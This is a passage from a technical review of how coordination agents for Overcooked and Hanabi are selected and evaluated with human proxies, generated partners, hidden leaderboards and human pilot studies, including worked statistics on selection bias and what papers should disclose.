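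Scores from different parts of a game could help distinguish people adapting to the self-play agent from the clone-trained agent having an advantage specific to clones. If people adapt, the self-play agent should do badly at the start and catch up towards the end. If the clone-trained agent's advantage was specific to clones, its lead should be smaller with people than with clones from the start. The published results are averages over whole games, so they don't show which happened.

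There is some evidence from individual layouts that the quality of the clone also matters. On Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor models of people, the clone-trained agent had little or no advantage with people. In one position on Asymmetric Advantages, the problem was instead the training, which produced an agent that left most of the hard work to its partner. Adaptation by people cannot fully explain those results.

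The HSP study gave people much more time to adapt, letting them play freely with all four agents, with no time limit, before playing for score. Weak agents scored closer to the others with people than with clones. On Counter Circuit, TrajDiv was 53 points behind MEP with clones but 27 behind with people, and on Coordination Ring the gap fell from about 17 points to 8. Adaptation would narrow the gaps in this way, but slowing down the agents could have had a similar effect by leaving more of the work to the person.

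But HSP's advantage over MEP appeared only with people, so adaptation does not always make agents look more alike. A person who discovers that an agent will collect onions from the counter can start passing them and raise the pair's score, but passing onions doesn't help with an agent that ignores them. People can learn to exploit an agent's strengths as well as avoid its weaknesses, while a fixed clone can't learn to do either.

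The best agent for people may therefore depend on how long they have played. In the GAMMA study, about half the participants called themselves novices at Overcooked, and scores rose as participants played more games. Random ordering kept this improvement from favouring one method, but the averages still describe people in their first few games. A checkpoint with one rigid, predictable routine might do badly in those games and well after an hour of practice, and neither a score with H_proxy nor a short human study would show the difference.

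### Which human games to count

Results with people also depend on which games the researchers include. After inspecting the recordings, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 of at most 300 games (60 people on five layouts). Some were broken, for example because the person did nothing. In many others, the person was not trying to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspected that these participants were testing the agent's limits because they knew it was an AI.

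The difference between the clone-trained agent and the self-play agent was not quite significant with the uncooperative games included (p = .06), but it was significant without them (p = .01). The clone-trained agent was significantly better than the agent from population-based training either way (p < .01).

This change is smaller than it sounds. The average scores were mostly similar in both analyses, and the uncooperative games mainly made the scores vary more. The direction of the difference stayed the same, and a move from .06 to .01 does not turn a false result into a true one. The researchers disclosed the exclusions and published both analyses.

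There are still reasons to be careful with the smaller p-value. Carroll and colleagues decided what to exclude after looking at the data, and they do not say whether the person judging a game knew which agent was playing. The agent can also affect how people behave. Someone might give up on cooking and start blocking an agent because it keeps blocking them, and removing that game would hide a real failure of the agent. The number of games removed was similar for each agent (15 with the clone-trained agent, 11 with self-play and 15 with population-based training), which gives no obvious sign of this problem but doesn't rule it out.

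Both analyses may also understate the uncertainty. Each person played up to five games with a single agent, so games by the same person are related. The reported degrees of freedom, 224 without the uncooperative games and 250 with them, suggest the test treated every game as a separate observation. The reported p < .01 for the overall comparison of agents on the full data also looks like a mistake, because an F value of 4.10 with these degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about .02.

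Which games to exclude depends partly on the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to measure how well two willing partners cook together, it makes sense to remove games with people who aren't trying. But an agent released to the public will also meet people who test its limits, so those games belong in the average when the purpose is to predict how it will do after release.

### Rankings with people also vary between studies

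Rankings with people also differ between studies, so a disagreement between a proxy's ranking and one study's ranking with people does not necessarily count against the proxy. Strouse and colleagues found that FCP beat the clone-trained agent. In the GAMMA study, the clone-trained agent beat FCP by 54 to 26 on Counter Circuit and by 85 to 34 on Multi-strategy Counter, where it was the best of all the baselines, ahead of MEP at 64 and CoMeDi at 27.

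The choice between onion and tomato soup probably explains much of the result on Multi-strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues found that the CoMeDi population never learned any strategy with tomatoes. Mixing the onion and tomato plans can leave the kitchen in a state the pair can't recover from, and CoMeDi's training method avoids partners who cause that. In the HSP experiments on Distant Tomato, every agent in the FCP population likewise learned to cook only onion soup.

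A cooperator trained only with partners who cook only onions has no practice following a person who picks up a tomato. Human recordings can contain both choices, so even a crude clone of human play can teach the cooperator about them. Strouse and colleagues used kitchens with only one recipe, where varied partners could cover most of what mattered without any human data.

This doesn't explain Counter Circuit, which also has one recipe. But the two versions of FCP also differed. The one in the GAMMA study had trained with agents from 8 self-play runs instead of 32, and it used a different learning algorithm and a different view of the kitchen. Each team implements FCP and the clone-trained agent in its own way, and the ranking of two methods can depend on how they are implemented.

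The GAMMA study also provides some evidence on how repeatable human rankings are when the same team repeats the tests. An appendix contains scores from an earlier round of human tests. Six methods appear in both that round and the final results: FCP, CoMeDi and the clone-trained agent, each with and without a generative model. These make 15 pairs on each of two layouts, and in 28 of the 30 pairs, the same method scored higher in both rounds. In the other two pairs, the methods' scores differed by less than 6 points in one of the rounds.

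The scores were less stable than the rankings. Eleven of the 12 averages were lower in the final round, by about 10 points on average. On Counter Circuit, the average for the cooperator trained with a model of the FCP population fell from 78 to 58. Liang and colleagues do not explain the lower scores, which could come from different participants or retrained agents. Most of the decline affected all the methods in the same direction, so their order changed much less.

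A test with people can therefore give a stable ranking of methods that differ by a soup or more, at least when one team repeats it on the same layouts. HSP's 21-point lead over MEP and GAMMA-HA's 38-point lead over the clone-trained agent are thus harder to dismiss as noise in the human results. A 5-point disagreement between proxy and people could much more easily be noise.

### When scores and preferences differ

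People can also prefer an agent that doesn't score higher. Strouse and colleagues asked participants after every two games which of their last two partners they preferred. The clone-trained agent and the population-play agent delivered similar numbers of soups, but people clearly preferred the clone-trained agent (p = .003). Their preference for FCP over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = .047), even though FCP delivered many more soups, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for four such comparisons.

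Liang and colleagues point out one reason an agent's score can differ from people's ratings of it: a person can make up for a bad partner by doing the work alone, which protects the score but makes the game more annoying. In their study, CoMeDi got high ratings on Counter Circuit although its score was well below MEP's. On Multi-strategy Counter, adding a generative model to clone-based training did not raise the score, but people rated the resulting agent more favourably.

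In the HSP study, people ranked the agents after the free-play stage, before the games for score. On Distant Tomato, people strongly preferred HSP, although it did not outscore the others later. They may have valued an agent that followed their choice of soup. On Coordination Ring, people ranked MEP slightly above HSP, though the two scored nearly the same.

Selecting a checkpoint by its score with a proxy ignores how people feel about playing with it. H_proxy predicts which key a person would press, but not whether the person would want to play again. Two checkpoints could deliver the same number of soups as each other, both with H_proxy and with people, even if people found one much more irritating.

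### From training methods to checkpoints

Agreement between a proxy's ranking of methods and their ranking with people is weak evidence that the proxy can choose among checkpoints of one method, mainly because methods tend to differ more than checkpoints do. In the GAMMA study, the nine methods' average scores with people on Counter Circuit ranged from 26 to 91, with a standard deviation of about 19 points. Late checkpoints from one successful run may differ by only a few points, so a proxy can be accurate enough to rank methods but not to rank those checkpoints.

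In the simple model of the selected score, suppose that proxy-specific gain has a standard deviation of 10 points and sampling noise has one of 5, for both methods and checkpoints. Suppose also that real quality with people has a standard deviation of 20 points across methods but 5 across checkpoints. These figures are illustrative, although 20 is close to the spread in the GAMMA study.

| Candidates | Spread in quality with people | Correlation of proxy and human scores | Pairs that the proxy ranks correctly |
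|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 20 points | 0.87 | 84% |
| Checkpoints of one run | 5 points | 0.41 | 63% |

The proxy's errors are the same size in both rows. It ranks five out of six pairs of methods correctly, which would look like a successful validation. But it ranks fewer than two in three pairs of checkpoints correctly, and guessing would get half of them right.

Averaging over seeds makes methods even easier to compare, because a quirk that helps one agent with H_proxy affects only part of its method's score. A checkpoint's score comes from a single agent and includes the full effect of its quirks, so the proxy-specific gain could be larger among checkpoints than the example assumes. It could also be smaller, because checkpoints from one run share many behaviors.

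Checking a choice between checkpoints with people would take many more games. In the HSP study, scores with people on Counter Circuit had a standard deviation of roughly 28 points, if the published spreads describe single games. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 21-point difference at the usual 5% level, a study would need about 28 games with each agent. For a 5-point difference, it would need about 490, assuming the games are independent. Having each person play with both checkpoints would reduce this number, but it would still be far more than the 72 games each agent got in that study.

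If a run collapses late in training, its best and last checkpoints may differ by several soups, and a proxy that ranks methods correctly would probably score the best one higher. An untrained checkpoint is also easy to tell from a finished one. The evidence from methods supports using a proxy to avoid bad checkpoints like these, but not trusting it to find the best of 50 competent ones.

A direct test would have people play with the checkpoint that has the best proxy score and with another drawn at random from the same run. None of the studies by Carroll and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, Strouse and colleagues or the HSP researchers reports this comparison. Participants in these studies played with agents from different training methods, so the results cannot show how much of a checkpoint's lead with the proxy would remain with people.

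## Selection protocols that limit fitting to the proxy

Researchers can limit fitting to a human proxy by selecting the checkpoint without a proxy, by selecting it with one proxy and reporting its score with another, or by letting people choose among a few finalists.

| Protocol | Error it removes | Error it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | Optimism from choosing among checkpoints | The run may have collapsed by then | None |
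| Random seed | Optimism from choosing among seeds | A poor seed may reach people | None beyond training the seeds |
| Cross-play | Fitting to a human proxy | Fitting to habits common among the seeds | More simulated games |
| Separate reporting proxy | Luck and single-proxy quirks in the published score | Errors that both proxies share | Fewer recorded games for each proxy |
| Generated partners | Dependence on one narrow clone | Behaviour the designers did not think of | As many as 194 extra training runs |
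| Hidden proxies | Repeated tuning against the test | Whatever the hidden proxies get wrong | Hosting, and data withheld from other researchers |
| Proxy shortlist, then human pilot | Much of the proxy's error in the final choice | Noise from a small pilot | Human games spent on choosing |

### Rules that need no human proxy

The simplest rule is to fix the length of training in advance and keep the last checkpoint. Checkpoint selection does not inflate that checkpoint's score, because nobody compared it with the others. The rule fails if a team looks at proxy scores and then decides to stop at, for example, 60 million steps, because the team has then chosen a checkpoint by its proxy score.

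For seeds, the equivalent is to draw one at random, as several recent teams did for their games with people, but a single draw can be far from the method's average. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports scores over ten seeds for its own method, whose training partners learn to avoid certain situations. When its agents played with agents from other seeds, they averaged 256 points on Cramped Room with a standard deviation of 1, so the choice of seed would make little difference there. On Counter Circuit, they averaged 168 with a standard deviation of 32. If those scores are roughly normal, about one seed in six falls below 136.

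Both rules can therefore pair people with a poor or unstable agent. Suppose four of five runs produce agents that score 120 with people, and the fifth collapses late in training and scores 20. Drawing runs at random gives an average score of 100. That average is right for someone who will train once and use the resulting agent, but too low for someone who would notice the collapse and train again. A fifth of the participants would also play with the collapsed agent.

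Setting a minimum standard in advance would prevent the worst fitting to the proxy. For example, a team could reject any agent that fails to deliver three soups when paired with a copy of itself, then choose at random from the rest. This is still selection, but a low standard removes only failures and leaves little room for fitting to a partner.

Cross-play gives a ranking without any human data. For an agent c_i, the score is

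X(c_i) = the average of J(c_i, c_j) over agents c_j from the other seeds

and the rule keeps the agent with the highest X. With five seeds and 20 checkpoints each, a team could pair every checkpoint with the last checkpoints of the other four seeds, which takes about 400 pairings. Researchers commonly report cross-play scores, and nothing prevents them from using the same games to choose an agent, provided that they report a different score afterwards.

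Cross-play pairs agents trained from different seeds, which exposes conventions that work only between copies of the same agent. In the state-blocking study, ordinary self-play agents scored 287 on Coordination Ring with their own copies but only 41 with agents from other seeds. On Asymmetric Advantages, they scored 500 with their own copies and 499 with agents from other seeds, so cross-play would hardly help to choose an agent there.

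However, a habit that most seeds share raises the cross-play score whether or not people share it. Zhang and colleagues found that their training partners disagreed about which way to carry an onion around Coordination Ring. Suppose three of five agents always go clockwise and two always go anticlockwise, and a pair scores 200 if they agree and 100 if they don't. Each clockwise agent averages 150 with the other four, and each anticlockwise agent averages 125. Selecting by cross-play would therefore pick a clockwise agent even if nearly all human players go anticlockwise. The best argument for the rule is that an agent able to go either way would outscore all five.

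A stricter version uses partners produced by other training methods. Wang and colleagues warn that this can make a comparison unfair, because some of those partners may resemble the ones an agent trained with. Fictitious co-play, for example, trains with self-play agents, so it has an advantage when tested with them. Removing the overlapping partners doesn't solve the problem, because each method would then be tested with a different set of partners.

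### One proxy for choosing and another for reporting

If a team does select on a human proxy, it can keep a second one for the published score:

1. Divide the recorded human games into three parts, keeping all games by the same people together.
2. Train one clone on each part.
3. Use the first clone for training, if the method needs one, and the second to choose the checkpoint.
4. Fix the choice, then run the third clone once and publish that score.

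The published score is then free of luck and of the second clone's quirks, but not of errors that all the clones share. The agent is no better, because the chosen checkpoint is the same. If the team acts on the third clone's score, for example by changing a setting after a disappointing result, that clone becomes a selection partner and is no longer independent.

Recorded games are scarce, and splitting them between two clones leaves each with fewer to learn from. Zhang and colleagues split the 2019 games 70/30, which gave one clone 13 games and the other 5 on both Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. They write that the second clone is "used for evaluation only and is never used in training".

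According to that sentence, the clone wasn't used for training, but it may also have been used for selection. A researcher who scores three versions of a method with the clone and keeps the best could still say the clone was used only for evaluation. For example, Zhang and colleagues had to choose how much weight to give the new method's prediction task, and the paper doesn't specify which partner they used to choose it. They may have used cross-play, since they use it to show that removing the prediction task lowers the score.

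Two facts limit how much fitting was possible here. People played with a randomly drawn seed, and the method also scored highest with people. The team may also have already had a suitable partner for selection, since none of the compared methods, as described, trains with a clone of human play. That left the clone built from 70% of the games available for choosing settings. The paper could have settled the question by stating which scores the team looked at before fixing the method.

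### Partners generated from known preferences

ZSC-Eval, a toolkit from Wang and colleagues, replaces the single clone with a set of artificial partners with different goals. It needs no recorded games. It was built to compare training methods, but a team could also use its scores to choose a checkpoint.

To create a partner, the toolkit changes the reward that the partner receives during training:

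r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + w_1 φ_1(s, a) + … + w_m φ_m(s, a)

Here r is the game's own reward, φ_j is 1 if event j happens in state s under the players' actions a and 0 otherwise, and w_j is how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. In Overcooked, picking up an onion from the dispenser can have a weight of −20, 0 or 10. Delivering a soup can have a weight of −20 or 0, so some partners prefer to leave deliveries to others. At most three weights can be nonzero, and none can exceed 20 in absolute value. These limits, together with the game's own reward, discourage partners from sabotaging the kitchen.

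Each partner trains alongside a second agent that receives only the normal reward. The second agent becomes an approximate best response, meaning the agent that scores highest with that partner. Wang and colleagues generated up to 194 such pairs and discarded any that could not deliver any soup.

Many of the remaining partners are redundant. A partner who hates onions and a partner who loves dishes behave differently, but the best response to both may be to fetch the onions. A test with both would count the same skill twice. The toolkit therefore selects partners by the diversity of their best responses. For each partner i, it counts how often each event occurs in the best response's play and puts the average counts in a vector θ_i. The best-response diversity of a set of partners is

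BR-Div = det(K), where K_ij = θ_i · θ_j

The determinant is large if the vectors point in different directions and zero if one of them is a combination of the others. For two best responses with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. With (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and with two identical vectors it is 0. There are too many sets to try them all, so the toolkit repeatedly samples sets with probability proportional to their determinant and keeps the one with the largest determinant. Then it adds half-trained copies of the chosen partners, with which the best response earns about half as much.

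The determinant cannot rank sets with more partners than kinds of event, because it is always zero for them. It also reflects only the events someone chose to count, so two best responses with the same counts look identical even if one keeps out of its partner's way and the other keeps bumping into its partner.

Finally, the toolkit scores an agent by its best-response proximity. With two players, this is

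BR-Prox(c) = the interquartile mean, over partners p, of J(c, p) / J(BR(p), p)

where BR(p) is the approximate best response to p. The division puts easy and difficult partners on the same scale. Suppose the best possible score is 200 with partner A and 40 with partner B. One checkpoint scores 160 and 10, and another scores 120 and 36. The first has the higher average score, 85 to 78. But it reaches only 80% and 25% of what is possible, while the second reaches 60% and 90%, so the second has the higher average ratio. If BR(p) trained badly, the denominator is too small and every checkpoint looks better with that partner than it should.

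The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. This makes comparisons between methods steadier, but the measure is questionable for choosing an agent that people will use. With 20 partners, a checkpoint could score zero with five of them and lose no more than if it had done slightly worse than average with those five. A team that selects on this measure should also look at the lowest ratios.

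#### The check against human rankings

Wang and colleagues compared the toolkit with 145 people, each of whom played with seven agents on two layouts. They ranked five training methods by score with each kind of partner and calculated each ranking's rank correlation with the ranking from human partners, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The last column, calculated from the published ranks, leaves out self-play because it came last with every kind of partner, which can raise the correlation.

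| Layout | Partners | Correlation, five methods | Correlation without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Generated partners | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring | Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | Generated partners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxy | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 0.10 | −0.80 |

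The generated partners did better than the human proxy on one layout and equally well on the other. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ordering of four methods has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human ordering exactly. The comparison also leaves out two of the seven agents that people played with.

On Counter Circuit, MEP ranked first and HSP third with the human proxy, but the two swapped places with people. The HSP study had also found that MEP ranked higher with clones and HSP higher with people. Evaluation with clones therefore undervalued HSP on this layout in two studies with different participants.

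But HSP may have had an unfair advantage with the generated partners because it builds its own training partners in much the same way, a similarity Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Across nine layouts and three population sizes, HSP ranked first in 13 of 27 comparisons, more than any other method. People gave HSP the same rank as the toolkit did on Counter Circuit but ranked it one place lower on Coordination Ring, so the human results neither confirm nor rule out a small bias.

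The same concern applies wherever training and test partners are generated the same way. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on games with partners who have private preferences, and draws its test partners from the same initial pool. The test partners are new individuals, but their preferences are combinations of the same events. A team that trains this way should report results with a different kind of partner.

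Scoring 100 checkpoints would take 100,000 episodes with 20 partners and 50 episodes per partner, the numbers Wang and colleagues use on most layouts. Training the candidates takes more computation than scoring them. The test's designers also have to list in advance the game events that matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is hard to complete, and weights on events such as picking up an onion can't represent a person who plays slowly, gets distracted or learns during the game.

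### Hidden proxies for Hanabi

The three-part split relies on researchers not to use the reporting proxy before the final evaluation. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* keeps the proxies on a server, so researchers don't control access to them.

The challenge uses Hanabi, in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and try to build five stacks of cards in order. A perfect score is 25, and a third mistake ends the game with a score of 0. The organisers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi community. They released 1,858 of the two-player games and 1,221 of the three-player games, and kept the rest private.

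They built four proxies from the full data, two for each number of players. Each began as a clone with a memory of the game so far, so it can respond to what its partner has done. Clones alone were too fragile. The three-player ones scored 0 in about 71% of games with their own copies, because they lost their way in situations that the records didn't cover. The organisers therefore continued training by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the clone:

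loss = (1 − λ) × (reinforcement-learning loss) + λ × KL(clone, proxy)

The KL term measures how much the proxy's action probabilities differ from the clone's, and λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. After this training, the three-player proxies scored 0 in only 0.27% of games.

Better play is useful only if it is still human play, and the organisers tested this in three ways:

- **Playing with the clones.** One three-player clone averaged 7.2 with its own copies but 18.9 with two proxies. An agent trained from the same clone without the penalty averaged 4.0 with its own copies and only 6.9 with two proxies.
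- **Predicting human moves.** On unseen two-player games, the proxies' most probable move was the human one 63% of the time, compared with 67% for the clones. In three-player games, the figures were 44% and 51%.
- **Matching habits.** The organisers measured how often players gave a hint when they could, and how much they knew about the cards they played. On both measures, the proxies came within 0.03 of the human records, on a scale from 0 to 1.

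The penalty clearly kept the proxies close to the clones. It is less certain that they are close to people, because the first test compares them with the clones they were developed from, and two averages can match while individual decisions differ. The second test is the most direct, and it shows that the proxies are slightly less human-like than the clones but play much better. The organisers have not yet tested the proxies in games with people.

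#### What limited access prevents

A team must register its experiment and then receives a private key for a single run of 1,000 games. The result goes on a public leaderboard. A team cannot score 100 checkpoints with the hidden proxies and submit the best, so it must choose a checkpoint by some other measure. For three of their own baselines, the organisers trained three seeds and chose the one that best predicted human moves in a validation set.

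That choice is independent of the proxies, but it may be little better than a random draw. In the two-player results, plain cloning predicted human moves best but had the lowest score with the proxies, 2.1. An agent trained to play well with a clone predicted moves far worse but scored 19.4. The seeds also hardly differed on the validation set.

Another result shows why the organisers withhold the data. When they trained the same kind of agent with a clone built from the entire collection, its two-player score rose from 19.4 to 22.6, and its three-player score from 11.9 to 18.8. The agent may have learned more about people, or it may have fitted the proxies, which were built from the same games. Only tests with people could distinguish these explanations. If the full data were public, every team could make this gain, and the leaderboard would no longer show which of the two had raised a team's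 score.

Selection can still happen through the leaderboard. If 50 equally good agents enter, the top one will rank first by luck. With 1,000 games, the effect is small for competent agents. The two-player proxies' own scores vary by about 2 points from game to game, so luck would raise the top score among 50 entries by about 0.15 points. The problem is more serious if a team registers repeatedly, or if later teams copy whatever scored well, because the field then gradually adapts to four particular networks.

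Limited access cannot correct errors in the proxies. All four went through the same training and learned from one community, whose members follow a shared set of written conventions. An agent could get the top score by mastering those conventions and still fail with someone who learned Hanabi from a friend. Keeping a proxy secret stops researchers from learning its errors, but an agent that happens to suit those errors will still score higher than it should.

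### A proxy shortlist and a small human pilot

Only games with people can reveal an error that all the proxies share, so a team can reserve some of its human participants for choosing the checkpoint. For example, a team might have 5 seeds with 20 checkpoints each and be able to afford 100 participants who play five games each.

1. Score all 100 checkpoints with four proxies of different kinds, 100 episodes with each, and average the four scores.
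2. Keep the best checkpoint from each seed, which gives five finalists.
3. Have 50 people play one game with each finalist, in random order, and choose the finalist with the highest average.
4. Have 50 new people play five games each with the chosen agent, and publish only those scores.

The expected benefit depends on assumptions. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that real quality and proxy-specific gain each have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.75 between checkpoints of the same run, and that a score from 100 episodes has 5 points of noise. Suppose also that half the variance of each proxy's specific gain is common to all four proxies, and that scores in single games with people vary by 28 points.

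Within one run, the quality of the checkpoints then has a variance of 25. Averaging over four proxies reduces the variance of the proxy-specific gain from 25 to about 15.6 and that of the noise from 25 to about 6.3. The average proxy score has a variance of about 47, or a standard deviation of 6.8. The expected maximum of 20 standard normal draws is 1.87, so each finalist is better with people than its run's average by

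1.87 × 25 / 6.8 ≈ 7 points

The finalists still differ in quality, with a variance of about 90, mostly because they come from different runs. Fifty pilot games each leave a noise variance of 28² / 50, or about 16. The expected maximum of five draws is 1.16, so the pilot adds

1.16 × 90 / √(90 + 16) ≈ 10 points

The chosen agent is therefore about 17 points better than an average checkpoint. Its pilot score is still about 2 points too high, because choosing by pilot score also favoured agents that got lucky, so the last step needs new games. Having new people play them guards against fitting to the first group.

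The table compares this with other ways to spend the same 500 games.

| Design | Expected gain with people | Games for choosing | Games for reporting | Standard error of the published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint at random | 0 points | 0 | 500 | 1.3 points |
| One at random from each seed, then the pilot | 11 points | 250 | 250 | 1.8 points |
| Best with the four proxies, no pilot | 15 points | 0 | 500 | 1.3 points |
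| Proxy shortlist, then the pilot | 17 points | 250 | 250 | 1.8 points |

Random choice yields a much weaker agent, though its score is slightly more precise. It is still the better design for measuring how well a training method typically performs, especially if each participant gets a newly drawn agent. The two-stage design instead measures the best agent that a team could find.

The pilot adds only 2 points per game, a tenth of a soup, to the gain from the proxies alone. With a smaller pilot of 10 games per finalist, the expected gain falls to about 15 points, the same as without a pilot, because noisy human scores replace a fairly good proxy ranking. A team with few participants should combine the human and proxy scores instead of choosing among finalists by the human scores alone.

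The stronger reason to run the pilot is that it protects against a training run whose proxy scores are misleading. Suppose every checkpoint in one run has learned a habit that adds 80 points with all four proxies but leaves the agents 20 points worse than average with people. Selection by proxy alone would almost certainly choose an agent from that run, and the result would be about 13 points below an average checkpoint. In the two-stage design, that run supplies one finalist, the pilot reveals its poor performance with people, and the expected gain is still about 16 points.

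This protection depends on taking one finalist from each seed. If the team took the five checkpoints with the highest proxy scores, all five could come from the run with the bad habit, and people would have nothing better to choose.

The standard errors assume that games by the same person are independent, so they are somewhat too small. Comparing methods also requires a separate shortlist and pilot for each baseline, so comparing six would take 600 participants if each person played with agents from only one method.

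### What a paper needs to disclose

A reader can judge a selected checkpoint's score only if the paper describes how the team selected the checkpoint. The middle column shows what the team in the example would write.

| Item | Entry for the two-stage example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 100, from 5 seeds with 20 checkpoints each, all with one group of settings | Estimate how far the maximum exceeds the average |
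| Selection partner | Four named proxies, then 50 people | Check that the reporting partner is different |
| Episodes | 100 per checkpoint with each proxy; 50 pilot games per finalist | Estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck |
| Search for the baselines | The same 100 candidates, proxies and pilot for every method | Separate a better method from a larger search |
| Unselected agents | Proxy scores of all 100 checkpoints; pilot scores of all five finalists | See how unusual the chosen agent is |

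The number of candidates should include everything the team tried and abandoned, so testing six groups of settings with the same proxies would make it 600.

Whether each method got an equal search over settings is the hardest item for readers to reconstruct. The state-blocking study reports testing four penalty sizes and five limits on the number of blocked situations, then choosing the best values for each layout. For the baselines, it lists a single group of settings for all layouts. On Counter Circuit, the new method scored 168 in cross-play, compared with 107 for the best baseline. If the tuning covered all 20 combinations and they were equally good, luck might have raised the best score by about 19 points, given the spread between seeds. The unequal search therefore probably doesn't explain the whole 61-point lead, though it could have explained a lead of 15 points.

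The scores of the unselected seeds may be the most informative item, and publishing them takes almost no work. If the five finalists average 142, 139, 138, 136 and 134 points in the pilot, the choice among them hardly mattered, and anyone who repeats the training can expect a similar agent. If they average 160, 120, 118, 115 and 112 instead, the chosen agent may well be good, but anyone who repeats the training should expect a score closer to 120 than to 160.
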